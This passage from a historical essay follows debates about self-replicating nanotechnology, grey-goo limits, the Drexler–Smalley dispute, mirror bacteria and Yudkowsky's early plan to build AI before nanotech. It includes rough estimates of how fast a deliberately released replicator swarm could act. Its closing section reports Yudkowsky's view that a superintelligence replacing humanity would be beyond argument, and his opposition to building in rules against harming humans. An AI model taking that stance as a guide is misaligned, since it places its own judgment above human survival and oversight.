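In October, Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that Joy was right about the dangers but wrong about the remedy of giving up whole fields. He often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He saw nanotechnology as the outcome of a trend towards smaller parts in every industry, pursued by so many separate projects that nobody could close it down. He argued that a broad ban would stop cancer treatments along with weapons, and would drive the remaining work underground, where terrorists might be the only experts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* similarly argues that attempts to block the research would fail and would mostly delay the responsible groups who might have built defences.

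Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers give up particular designs, namely machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment and machines that carry their own instructions for copying. Ralph Merkle had designed an alternative to the second kind, which he called the broadcast architecture. Each machine has to receive its instructions from a central computer, so copying stops when the computer stops sending. Living cells can't work this way because each one carries its own DNA, so Kurzweil thought nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect. The design protects well against accidents, but it can't stop an engineer from deliberately putting the instructions inside the machine.

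Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people can live with replicators. He estimated that the harm they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks. But the owner of an infected computer can switch it off, restore a backup and install a fix, and a doctor can't do that with a patient. Kurzweil answered that people would respond far more intensely to something lethal. The Covid-19 pandemic gives some support to both sides. Countries began vaccinating people within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, but the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic led to about 15 million additional deaths in 2020 and 2021.

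John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Joy had left society out of his argument. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They noted that genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable a year earlier, until protests and boycotts forced companies to retreat. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they added that experts in 1974 had predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were only about a hundred.

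Brown and Duguid's best argument is that all replication depends on its surroundings. An Australasian seaweed had spread across the seabed off the coasts of France and California because it found suitable conditions and no predators. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of hosts. People can also change the conditions, by washing their hands, building sewers or disconnecting an infected computer. Brown and Duguid expected the first artificial replicators to be feeble and able to survive only in a laboratory, which would give people a good deal of control over them.

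Their reassurances about robots have aged badly. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's linguistic competence, which language models have since surpassed. They also cited experts at a 2000 robotics conference who rated the chance that robots would eventually displace humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. The argument about environments doesn't carry over easily to intelligent machines either, because they could build what they need, whereas seaweed depends on the seabed it finds.

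### Copying and improving

Joy wrote of robots making "evolved copies" of themselves, which combines self-replication with self-improvement. These two processes need not occur together. The replicators in Drexler's bottle only copied themselves. Self-improvement changes what a machine can do and might not increase the number of machines.

Self-replication and self-improvement have different limits. A replicator needs matter and energy, and has to get rid of its waste heat. A mind that redesigns itself needs ideas, computing power and time for experiments. Grey goo could consume a continent without becoming more intelligent, while an AI could in principle become much more intelligent inside one data centre, without any extra material. Looking for signs of replicators, such as missing forests or rising temperatures, would therefore not reveal such an AI.

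Identical copies share the same weaknesses, so a defence that stops one should stop them all, whereas a machine that improves itself might find a way round it. Mutation blurs this distinction somewhat, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without any intelligence. But more than three billion years of evolution have made bacteria very good at surviving without giving them the ability to design anything.

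Self-replication and self-improvement are different kinds of risk, although each can make the other worse. They combine most easily in software. Someone who has a program that can do AI research can copy it onto every suitable computer, and all the copies can then work on a better version. A ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild would not affect this, because the programs would run on ordinary computers that people had built and plugged in.

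### The heat of a replicating swarm

In the same month as Joy's essay, Freitas (2000) published *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, which he called a first effort to quantify the danger of grey goo. Joy had feared that a simple laboratory accident could cause it. Freitas thought an accident very unlikely, because a machine that can eat every kind of living matter would be extremely hard to design. He then asked how fast such machines could work if somebody did build them.

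He estimated that all living matter weighs about $5 \times 10^{15}$ kilograms. A little under a quarter of it is carbon, which the replicators would turn into diamond-like copies of themselves. His smallest plausible replicator has 70 million atoms and two arms, each of which places a million molecules a second, and it copies itself in about 100 seconds. If every new part starts work as soon as it is finished, the number of copying times needed to convert the biosphere is

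$$\ln \frac{1.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{kg}}{1.7 \times 10^{-18}\ \text{kg}} \approx 76$$

which comes to 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. The top figure is the final mass of the replicators and the bottom one is the mass of the first.

This assumes that food is always within reach. Replicators that escaped from a single laboratory and drifted on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to spread around the world. Releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced places would cut that to six hours, so the fastest disasters would have to be deliberate.

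Heat sets a stricter limit. Following an estimate of Drexler's, Freitas assumed that the replicators would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built. The Earth can lose extra heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. The hotter the planet may become, the faster the replicators can work. If $T$ is the highest temperature allowed, the last doubling takes at least

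$$t = \frac{E}{4\pi R^2 \varepsilon \sigma T^4 - P}$$

Here $E$ is the heat the replicators release in that doubling, $R$ is the Earth's radius, $\varepsilon \sigma T^4$ is the heat each square metre radiates, and $P$ is the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Freitas left out the greenhouse effect, so the Earth in his calculation starts at about 8 degrees Celsius.

| Average surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
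|---|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100°C (water boils) | 12 days | 1 day | 17 minutes |

At 27°C, the swarm reaches the heat limit when it weighs only about 0.001 per cent as much as all living things. From then on, it can add only a fixed mass each day, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In the growth equation used earlier, the exponent $p$ has fallen from 1 to 0, and growth has changed from exponential to linear. Freitas calculated that this stage would last about seven months. For a swarm that warmed the planet by only 4 degrees, he gave 20 months, although in his table that is the time for the last doubling alone. In either case, he argued, people would notice early enough to release defensive machines.

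Hal Finney, who had debated the speed of progress with Hanson two years earlier, welcomed the numbers but was not reassured by them. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) pointed out that the result depends on how wasteful the replicators are. Freitas estimated that plants use 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. If replicators used 10 megajoules, the result would fall from seven months to three weeks. Finney also thought detection was not the hard part, because people would notice the loss of New York before a change in global temperature. Freitas's proposed defence included $10^{21}$ microscopic robots, enough to examine every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney doubted that anyone would have such robots while the attackers were still less efficient than plants.

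Freitas's figures suggest that even his wasteful replicators would be faster than he calculated. He multiplied 100 megajoules per kilogram by the mass of all living matter and got $5 \times 10^{23}$ joules, but less than a quarter of that matter would become replicators. Elsewhere in the paper he calculated that burning the whole biosphere would release only about $10^{23}$ joules. If the replicators had to shed only a fifth as much heat, they could finish in a fifth of the time, or about six weeks instead of seven months.

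Freitas's "grey dust" scenario would give even less warning. Replicators floating in the air would get carbon from carbon dioxide and energy from the sun. Instruments that measure sunlight could detect the dust once it blocked 1 per cent of the light, but it would darken the whole sky three and a half hours later. Freitas hoped that better dust monitors would detect it sooner.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, agreed with Finney and added that the analysis left out human cunning. A computer may reject wrong passwords almost perfectly, but this does not show that the internet is secure. He expected nanotechnology to produce weapons of a more ordinary kind before grey goo, so a safe answer to grey goo would not make nanotechnology safe.

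### Factories that cannot escape

The Foresight Institute had already begun to write rules, which a workshop in California drafted in 1999 and the institute revised the following year. Under these rules, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The rules also discourage designs that could evolve, and recommend that any device carrying its own blueprint encrypt it, so that a copying error would scramble the blueprint instead of producing a mutant. According to Brown and Duguid, the institute was following the example of the US National Institutes of Health, which had issued guidelines for genetic engineering.

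The guidelines are voluntary. Freitas wanted an immediate international moratorium on building artificial creatures that forage and reproduce. Yudkowsky thought this would attract publicity and risk a ban on all nanotechnology, so he preferred the guidelines for now. Nobody has tested them, because assemblers still don't exist.

In their 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, and Drexler went further and argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. In the factory they described, molecular machines are fixed in place like equipment on a production line. Some make small parts and others join these into larger ones. No machine needs to be able to copy itself, move around or live on natural materials. Like the desktop factory in Drexler's 2006 letter, the factory as a whole could still make another,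 but only while people supplied purified chemicals, power and instructions.

Phoenix and Drexler accepted that runaway replicators were physically possible. They thought building one would be very difficult and bring little benefit, and that governments should prohibit anything resembling one. They worried more about an arms race in other weapons. Their argument answers most of Joy's concern about accidents, since a machine fixed to a factory floor can't spread through the environment. It is a weaker answer to deliberate misuse, although someone who wanted to do harm would usually have easier weapons available.

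Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that fear of runaway replicators had hampered public debate and drawn attention away from strategic competition. He was partly responsible for this, because he had introduced most readers to the idea in 1986.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, a self-replicating danger that would be made by biologists instead of nanotechnologists. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Nobody can make one yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade and a lot of money.

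They were worried because living things recognise molecules partly by their shape. Immune systems might largely fail to notice a mirror bacterium, and the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. Brown and Duguid had relied on the environment to restrain replicators, but it might restrain mirror bacteria much less than ordinary ones. The scientists recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such attempts. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the scientists, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

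This is the kind of fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil had recommended. The scientists wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these might make long-lasting drugs. Mirror bacteria were also easier to give up than most of what Joy had in mind, because no company was selling them and no individual could make one from knowledge alone.

In February 2025, scientists discussed the warning at a meeting in California that marked fifty years since the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on limits for early genetic engineering. That year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life, and researchers met in Paris and Manchester to debate which steps toward it they should also avoid. Ting Zhu, a biologist in China who makes mirror-image molecules, objected in *Nature* that mirror bacteria were still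 very far off and that broad restrictions could hold back useful work.

Joy had cited the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe. The clock stood at nine minutes to midnight when he wrote. In January 2026 the *Bulletin* set it to 85 seconds to midnight and included mirror life among its concerns, noting that the international community still had no plan to deal with it.

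## The dispute over whether molecular assemblers can be built

Freitas's swarms, Drexler's sapphire block and Kurzweil's nanobots all depend on machines that put molecules exactly where an engineer wants them. Nobody has built such a machine, and from 2001 to 2003 Drexler and Richard Smalley argued about whether anyone could. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a carbon molecule shaped like a soccer ball.

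### What an assembler has to do

An assembler has to bring a reactive molecule to the right spot while heat makes everything vibrate. For an arm of stiffness $k_s$ at absolute temperature $T$, the typical error in any one direction is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k_s}}$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. Heat therefore doesn't rule assemblers out, provided that somebody can make such a small arm that stiff. This is one reason Drexler wanted to move from floppy proteins to diamond.

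An assembler also has to make very few mistakes. If each step fails with probability $p$ and one failure ruins the product, the chance of completing $N$ steps is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

Drexler's imagined replicator had a billion atoms. If its arm misplaced one atom in a billion on average, about 37 per cent of the copies would be perfect, but at one in a thousand, practically none would be. Spare parts and repairs would let the machine tolerate more errors, but it would then need a way to find them.

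Smalley also calculated that a single machine placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make 30 grams of material. Making useful quantities would take enormous numbers of machines, and the obvious way to get them is to have the machines build more machines.

Finally, engineers have to build the first assembler without using another. A chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book Drexler co-wrote in 1991, admits that the hard part is "at the bottom of the whole process", where molecules become large, complex parts. The Foresight Institute has put the chapter online as *bottom up technology*.

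### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley published his objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001, in an article titled *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. He wrote that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive. Both of his main objections had already come up under the same names in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, a 1997 interview in the *Los Angeles Times*.

Smalley wrote that when a bond forms, five to fifteen nearby atoms take part, in a space about a nanometre across. To control the reaction completely, a machine would need a manipulator for each atom. Manipulators are also made of atoms, so they would not all fit, which was the "fat fingers" problem. There was also a "sticky fingers" problem, because an atom might bond to the manipulator and not come off. Putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers", a phrase the Foresight Institute quotes.

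These are good objections to a robot that picks up single atoms, but weaker ones to a tool that carries a small molecule, because the atoms in a molecule already hold one another in place. Whether the molecule sticks to the tool then depends on which bond breaks when the tool pulls away. A chemist can try to choose a tool that holds the molecule less tightly than the workpiece does, though this may not be possible for every reaction an assembler would need.

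### Four letters

*Chemical & Engineering News* published four letters between the two men on 1 December 2003, under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler first accused Smalley of attacking a machine that nobody had proposed. He wrote that assemblers would position reactive molecules and, like enzymes and ribosomes, would not need "Smalley fingers". Smalley replied that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, because they contain more atoms to control. Drexler answered that atoms stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction. His argument was stronger on this point, because ordinary chemical reactions happen without fingers.

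The comparison with enzymes caused Drexler more trouble. Smalley wrote that enzymes work only in water, so they can't make anything that is unstable in water, and that biology can't make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials that modern technology needs. He asked where an assembler would get its enzymes and how it would recognise a damaged one. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the reactants together, and groups of atoms attached next to the reaction site would do the work of a solvent or catalyst. This proposal is coherent, but it meant Drexler could no longer use enzymes as evidence that the chemistry he needed exists.

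Smalley's claim about water was too broad. In the 1980s Alexander Klibanov, a chemist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had shown that some enzymes keep working in organic solvents with only a trace of water. In a June 2004 letter, which the Foresight Institute reprinted in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

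Smalley's best argument, in his last letter, was that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want. The atoms have to follow a particular path through a space with many dimensions, he argued, and a robot arm controls only a few of them. Drexler had said that if a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the reactants or their positions, or choose a different target. Smalley wrote that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of combinations would work.

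Drexler had given only one reaction in detail, in a diagram of a device that adds carbon to a strained molecule, twists through 90 degrees and pulls away. In 2008, Freitas and Merkle proposed nine molecular tools and 65 reaction sequences for building diamond and the tools themselves. They had checked the steps and many possible side reactions by quantum-chemical calculation, but not in a laboratory.

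Smalley never named a physical law that an assembler would break or showed that the list had to be short. Drexler outlined how to build the first machine but never explained it in detail. In his outline, self-assembly, perhaps with help from scanning probes, would produce molecular machines that work in liquid, and chemists would use the limited control these machines gave them to build better ones. He addressed errors and broken parts by referring Smalley to computers, redundancy and his own book.

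Both men had concerns beyond chemistry. Smalley thought that fear of nanobots threatened public support for research, and told Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children". Drexler thought that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect disarm itself.

### The money goes to materials

Part of the confusion came from the word "nanotechnology". *Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) contrasts three meanings of it. A laboratory director at Cornell University meant making smaller devices with chip-making techniques, an MIT chemist meant synthetic organic chemistry, and Drexler meant self-replicating robots that manipulate matter atom by atom.

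When President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, federal agencies defined the field as work on things between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. This included coatings, carbon nanotubes, sensors and drug carriers, none of which needed an assembler. Smalley's research fitted the definition well, and MIT Technology Review reported that his new centre at Rice cost $33 million. The magazine also described Zyvex, a start-up that intended to build Drexler's assembler. Zyvex ended up selling nanotube additives and equipment for electron microscopes.

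Two days after the four letters appeared, President Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. According to The New Atlantis, politicians who discussed the field's industrial potential were thinking of molecular manufacturing, while the industry was aiming for products such as stain-free trousers. The federal nanotechnology initiative has since spent more than $40 billion, very little of it on anything like an assembler. Because governments paid so few people to try to build one, the lack of an assembler after twenty years is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems. However, the company Zyvex had money and a founder who wanted to build an assembler, and it found other things easier to make.

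### What could be calculated and what could be predicted

The same law ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, random motion brings parts together until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water molecules do when they freeze. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006). *A Matter of Size* said that self-assembly was feasible for materials and moderately complex devices. The committee also went beyond its instructions to consider machines like Drexler's.

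In the chapter *Molecular Self-Assembly*, the committee wrote that such machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency to make large objects. Drexler had calculated, using accepted science, that they could achieve all this, but experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. The committee concluded that the machines' range of reactions, error rate, speed and efficiency could be calculated in theory, but that nobody could reliably predict what engineers would eventually attain.

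A chemist can calculate whether a gear made of a particular arrangement of atoms would hold together and turn. As the committee pointed out, this calculation doesn't show how to make the gear, and the tools needed to make it did not exist. The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which was right more than fifty years before the first satellite, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

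The committee accepted neither Smalley's "never" nor Drexler's confidence that assemblers could be built. One of its examples counts against Smalley's claim about water, since the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis doesn't operate in a watery environment. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theory.

### Atoms, DNA and proteins

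Researchers had already moved individual atoms into place. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported using a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a sharp tip that carries a tiny current, to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface and spell the company's name. They worked at 4 kelvin (−269°C) because xenon atoms barely stick to nickel and would have drifted away on a warmer surface.

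Researchers took longer to make and break stronger bonds. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues in Berlin used a microscope tip to carry out a complete chemical reaction. They cut iodine atoms off two ring-shaped molecules with electrons, pushed the rings together and joined them with another pulse of electrons. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back using mechanical force alone. In 2008 another team of Japanese and European researchers wrote "Si" by swapping tin and silicon atoms in a surface at room temperature. So a tip can release an atom it has picked up, at least in some cases.

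Other researchers built larger structures from DNA, whose strands join only where their sequences match. Nadrian Seeman proposed building with DNA in 1982, and in 1991 he and Junghuei Chen reported a DNA molecule connected like the edges of a cube. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded a long strand of viral DNA into smiley faces and other shapes about 100 nanometres across, using more than 200 short strands as staples. In 2010 Seeman's group described a DNA device that walked along a track and collected gold particles from up to three stations. A team in Munich built a DNA arm in 2018 and swung it with electric fields. These devices can position parts to within a few nanometres, or slightly more precisely, but they are too floppy to hold a molecule as steadily as an assembler would need to.

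Protein design has come closest to Drexler's original first stage. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues made a protein with a fold that no one had seen in nature. In 2008 Baker's laboratory reported slow enzymes designed for reactions that no known natural enzyme carried out. By 2022 the laboratory had designed protein axles that fit inside protein rings, but nothing to make them rotate. AI has since made protein design much easier. No one has taken the next step in Drexler's plan, which was to use protein machines to build tougher machines of ceramic or metal.

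### Placing carbon with a mechanical push

The work closest to Drexler's proposal now comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company backed by a banknote printer and the Canadian government. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on the work. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope with the usual arrangement reversed. Normally, a tip of uncertain shape scans a flat surface. Here, tall molecules standing on a surface act as the tips, and the workpiece is a flat silicon chip above them. Chemists made the molecules, so they know the structure of each tip. The team first used the tips to pull hydrogen atoms off the chip.

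In May 2026 the same company reported adding carbon, in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a three-legged molecule with a germanium atom at the top, which holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. They cleared two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a reactive site, removed the iodine with a voltage, and set the voltage to zero. They then brought the chip and the molecule together in steps of 0.05 nanometres. According to their simulations, the carbon bonds to the silicon, and pulling the chip and the molecule apart breaks the carbon's bond to the germanium.

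They placed nine pairs, or 18 atoms, in the shape of an X. They also added carbon to pairs already on the chip, which produced four-carbon chains that nobody had reported before. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers.

| Transfer | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
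| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Together, these rates give a 70 per cent chance of getting all four right. At a 93 per cent success rate, a run of 100 transfers would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. The work is also slow, because the researchers take an image after every small approach. At one transfer a minute, using one molecular tip at a time, placing a billion atoms would take about 950 years. The experiments also took place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, where the arm in the formula above would shake about a ninth as much as at room temperature.

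The outcome depends heavily on the tool and the surface. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, without the hydrogen that had protected the surroundings. It left a carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often tore out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced the molecule's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin. They used it to remove about ten atoms in an L shape. They also picked up a silicon atom that an earlier step had left in the wrong place, and described this as a preliminary form of error correction.

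Drexler was right that a tool without fingers can carry atoms to a chosen place and release them, though a push alone doesn't determine which reaction follows, as Smalley argued. The team got reliable results by choosing the tool and preparing the surface, as Drexler had said engineers would, but so far they have shown this for only a handful of reactions.

The results warrant caution because both papers are preprints, the company has applied for patents, and Blue and colleagues say that their data are not public. The researchers also identify their products mainly by comparing images with simulations. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) calls the carbon work another step towards advanced nanotechnology, but not yet a molecular assembler. Nothing the team has made can move or build anything else. Automation may speed up the work. AZoNano's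 *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules.

### The dates

*It's a Small, Small World*, an article in *Reason*, describes a Senate hearing at which Al Gore asked Drexler when nanotechnology would arrive, and says that Drexler hated to predict how long people would take to do anything. Even so, in 1986 he gave a range that extended to 2036, and in 1995 *Wired* reported that he expected the first assembler in 2015.

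He had also picked 2015 in a forecast for *Wired* two years earlier, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions. He wrote that by about then devices would shrink to molecular size and "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". A good phone in 2015 matched a few of the fastest supercomputers of 1993, so his forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100,000. No one had built an assembler by 2015 either, and the first report of anyone mechanically placing carbon pairs in a chosen pattern on silicon came eleven years later.

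Chemistry had been the obstacle to building assemblers from the start. *nanotech engines of hyperbole*, a 1993 *Wired* survey of laboratories, says that even sceptical chemists admitted the simulated bearings and gears would work if someone could push the atoms into place. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), Kurzweil predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s.

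### Impossible, distant or waiting for better design

Until his death in 2005, Smalley held that assemblers were physically impossible. Few scientists now defend the strong form of this view, and the Ottawa experiments, which guided reactions by mechanical motion in a vacuum, make it harder to defend. They don't refute his narrower claim that no such machine will ever copy itself. The science writer Philip Ball still scorns the early promises, and in *Techno-pipe dreams* he treats them as a warning against Silicon Valley's magical thinking. One can accept that warning without believing that chemistry forbids assemblers.

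A more common view is that assemblers are possible but far off, as in Hanson's estimate of one to three centuries. The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines* (2004), thinks that Drexler underestimated friction, thermal motion and the tendency of surfaces to rearrange themselves, though he has not claimed that Drexler's designs break any physical law. Blue and colleagues observed such rearrangement. When they removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms sometimes paired up in a new position, even at 4 kelvin, so a designer who specifies where every atom goes also has to make sure that the atoms will stay there.

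Drexler, Freitas and Merkle are more optimistic and think better design and a coordinated engineering effort could bring assemblers much sooner. The redesigned Ottawa tool is good evidence for their view, since the team expected from calculated bond strengths that carbon would work better than germanium for removing silicon, and it did. But the calculations were less helpful for adding carbon. The calculated strength of the bond to germanium was about 1 per cent higher than that of the bond to silicon, yet in the experiments the germanium bond was almost always the one that broke.

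## Which technology should come first

In *SITE*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list on New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a document called *The Plan to Singularity*. Its longest section explained what to do if nanotechnology arrived before AI, and most of the rest was about how to build AI first. Yudkowsky assumed that all these technologies would come and asked in which order.

### A race against assemblers

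Yudkowsky counted the plan as a success if it led to at least one mind that was smarter than any human and powerful enough to prevent catastrophe. Failure was any event that killed all intelligent life in the solar system. He thought AI was the most likely way to succeed and nanotechnology the most likely cause of failure.

To work out how much he had to hurry, he dated each technology in what he called CRNS time, for "current rate, no Singularity". A technology's CRNS date is the year it would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and no other technology on the list arrived first to speed it up.

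| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| People altered in childhood start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

Yudkowsky started from Drexler's forecast of 2015 and adjusted it for later news. His first estimate was an even chance by 2012, with a 95 per cent chance that the year would fall between 2002 and 2020. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments.

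On these dates, AI was ten years behind nanotechnology and uploading was thirty years behind. Yudkowsky thought money and programmers could close the ten-year gap, because AI is easy to invest in, but that nothing could close a thirty-year gap. This is how he arrived at his target of 2005 to 2010. He didn't think success was likely, and in August 1999 he told another subscriber that his chances were dropping into the thirties.

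He also explained how to choose between plans. Suppose one plan leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30 per cent and to the Singularity with a probability of 50 per cent, while another gives 20 and 45 per cent. The method is to multiply the probability of each future by its value and add up the results. He didn't work the example through, but it shows how much depended on his pessimism. In the futures that remain, 20 per cent under the first plan and 35 per cent under the second, neither event has happened yet. If the Singularity is worth 1, war is worth 0 and an undecided future is worth $w$, the second plan is better when

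$$0.45 + 0.35w > 0.50 + 0.20w$$

which means when $w$ is more than a third. Someone who thinks the world can carry on safely for a long time will give $w$ a high value and choose the plan with less war. Yudkowsky thought that an undecided world would almost certainly blow itself up in the end, so for him $w$ was low and a faster plan was worth some extra danger.

### Why he expected a war

Yudkowsky attributed the long nuclear peace to the limits of nuclear weapons. Only two countries had enough of them to damage the planet, and any other country would need years of visible effort to catch up. Both sides had built up their arsenals gradually, so each could always answer an attack. With assemblers, he thought, one person in a laboratory could go from nothing to a complete arsenal in hours. There would be many players, no warning and a large advantage in striking first. In an earlier message,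 from January 1999, he wrote that a nuclear power might attack as soon as it felt threatened by a rival's nanotechnology, so war could break out before anyone had used a nanoweapon.

He relied partly on a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a critic of military nanotechnology, which is on the Foresight Institute's website. Gubrud warned military planners against taking comfort from the Gulf War. The United States had beaten an isolated country whose weapons were a generation behind, which did not show what would happen if two equally advanced forces met.

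The comparison with nuclear weapons is sensible, but the claim that nanotechnology could produce a complete arsenal in hours is a guess. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take to write. If nanotechnology developed gradually in several countries, as he later thought possible, those countries would have time to build forces that deterred one another.

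A subscriber who posted as den Otter wanted a group of people to upload themselves simultaneously before anyone built an AI. In July 1999 Yudkowsky, who still expected nanotechnology in 2015, called the proposal absurd because it meant preventing a nanotechnological war for 45 years and the creation of AI for 40. He wrote that he would believe in it when den Otter had ended all war and eliminated drug use. Den Otter pointed out that Yudkowsky's own dates left five years between nanotechnology and AI, which was ample time to wipe out civilisation.

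Den Otter also asked why uploading should take until 2040 if assemblers arrived in 2015. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered with a second set of dates, counted from the invention of nanotechnology.

| Time after nanotechnology | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Self-copying weapons |
| 6 months | Spacecraft |
| 1 year | Shields against grey goo |
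| 2 years | A working colony on the Moon |
| 4 years | Uploading |
| 6 years | Uploading kiosks in supermarkets |

He expected that no shield would ever work against the weapons. Den Otter was right that nanotechnology would speed up uploading, but on this schedule uploading would still come almost four years too late.

In the same message, Yudkowsky conceded that he had wrongly attributed the date of 2040 to Merkle's paper on mapping the brain. Den Otter had read the paper and found no such date in it. Yudkowsky still thought he remembered the estimate from somewhere, and he kept 2040 in the plan he published five months later.

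Other reasons for preferring AI didn't depend on when each technology would arrive. If governments banned the research, people could try to run an AI in secret on a network of home computers, using encryption. Brain surgery requires a hospital, and uploading requires an enormous laboratory. Altering a child's brain would also face legal obstacles, and researchers would then have to wait for the child to grow up. Yudkowsky still offered to contribute brain scans and genetic material to anyone who tried to enhance people, and he expected enhanced people to join him in building AI.

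### A smarter mind and the right goals

The dates suggest AI might arrive before nanotechnology, but Den Otter and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether that would be better. Den Otter thought it would be worse, since some people might survive a war but a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought AI and nanotechnology were equally destructive as weapons, since either could devastate the Earth, but that an AI could have a conscience.

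Yudkowsky put the chance that superintelligences would be benevolent at 50 per cent, because on some days he thought it was 10 per cent and on others 70. Den Otter asked whether he would get into a machine that killed its user nine times out of ten. Yudkowsky answered that even a 10 per cent chance was better than the 1 per cent chance of success he gave den Otter's plan.

Yudkowsky did not regard losing this seemingly desperate gamble with everyone's life as a failure. In another message sent the same day, he wrote that he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right". He didn't know what was right and thought superintelligences would know better, so he saw no grounds for arguing with them if they decided to replace humanity. He would oppose anyone who tried to program human extinction into the first AIs, and equally anyone who tried to program in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws against harming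 humans.

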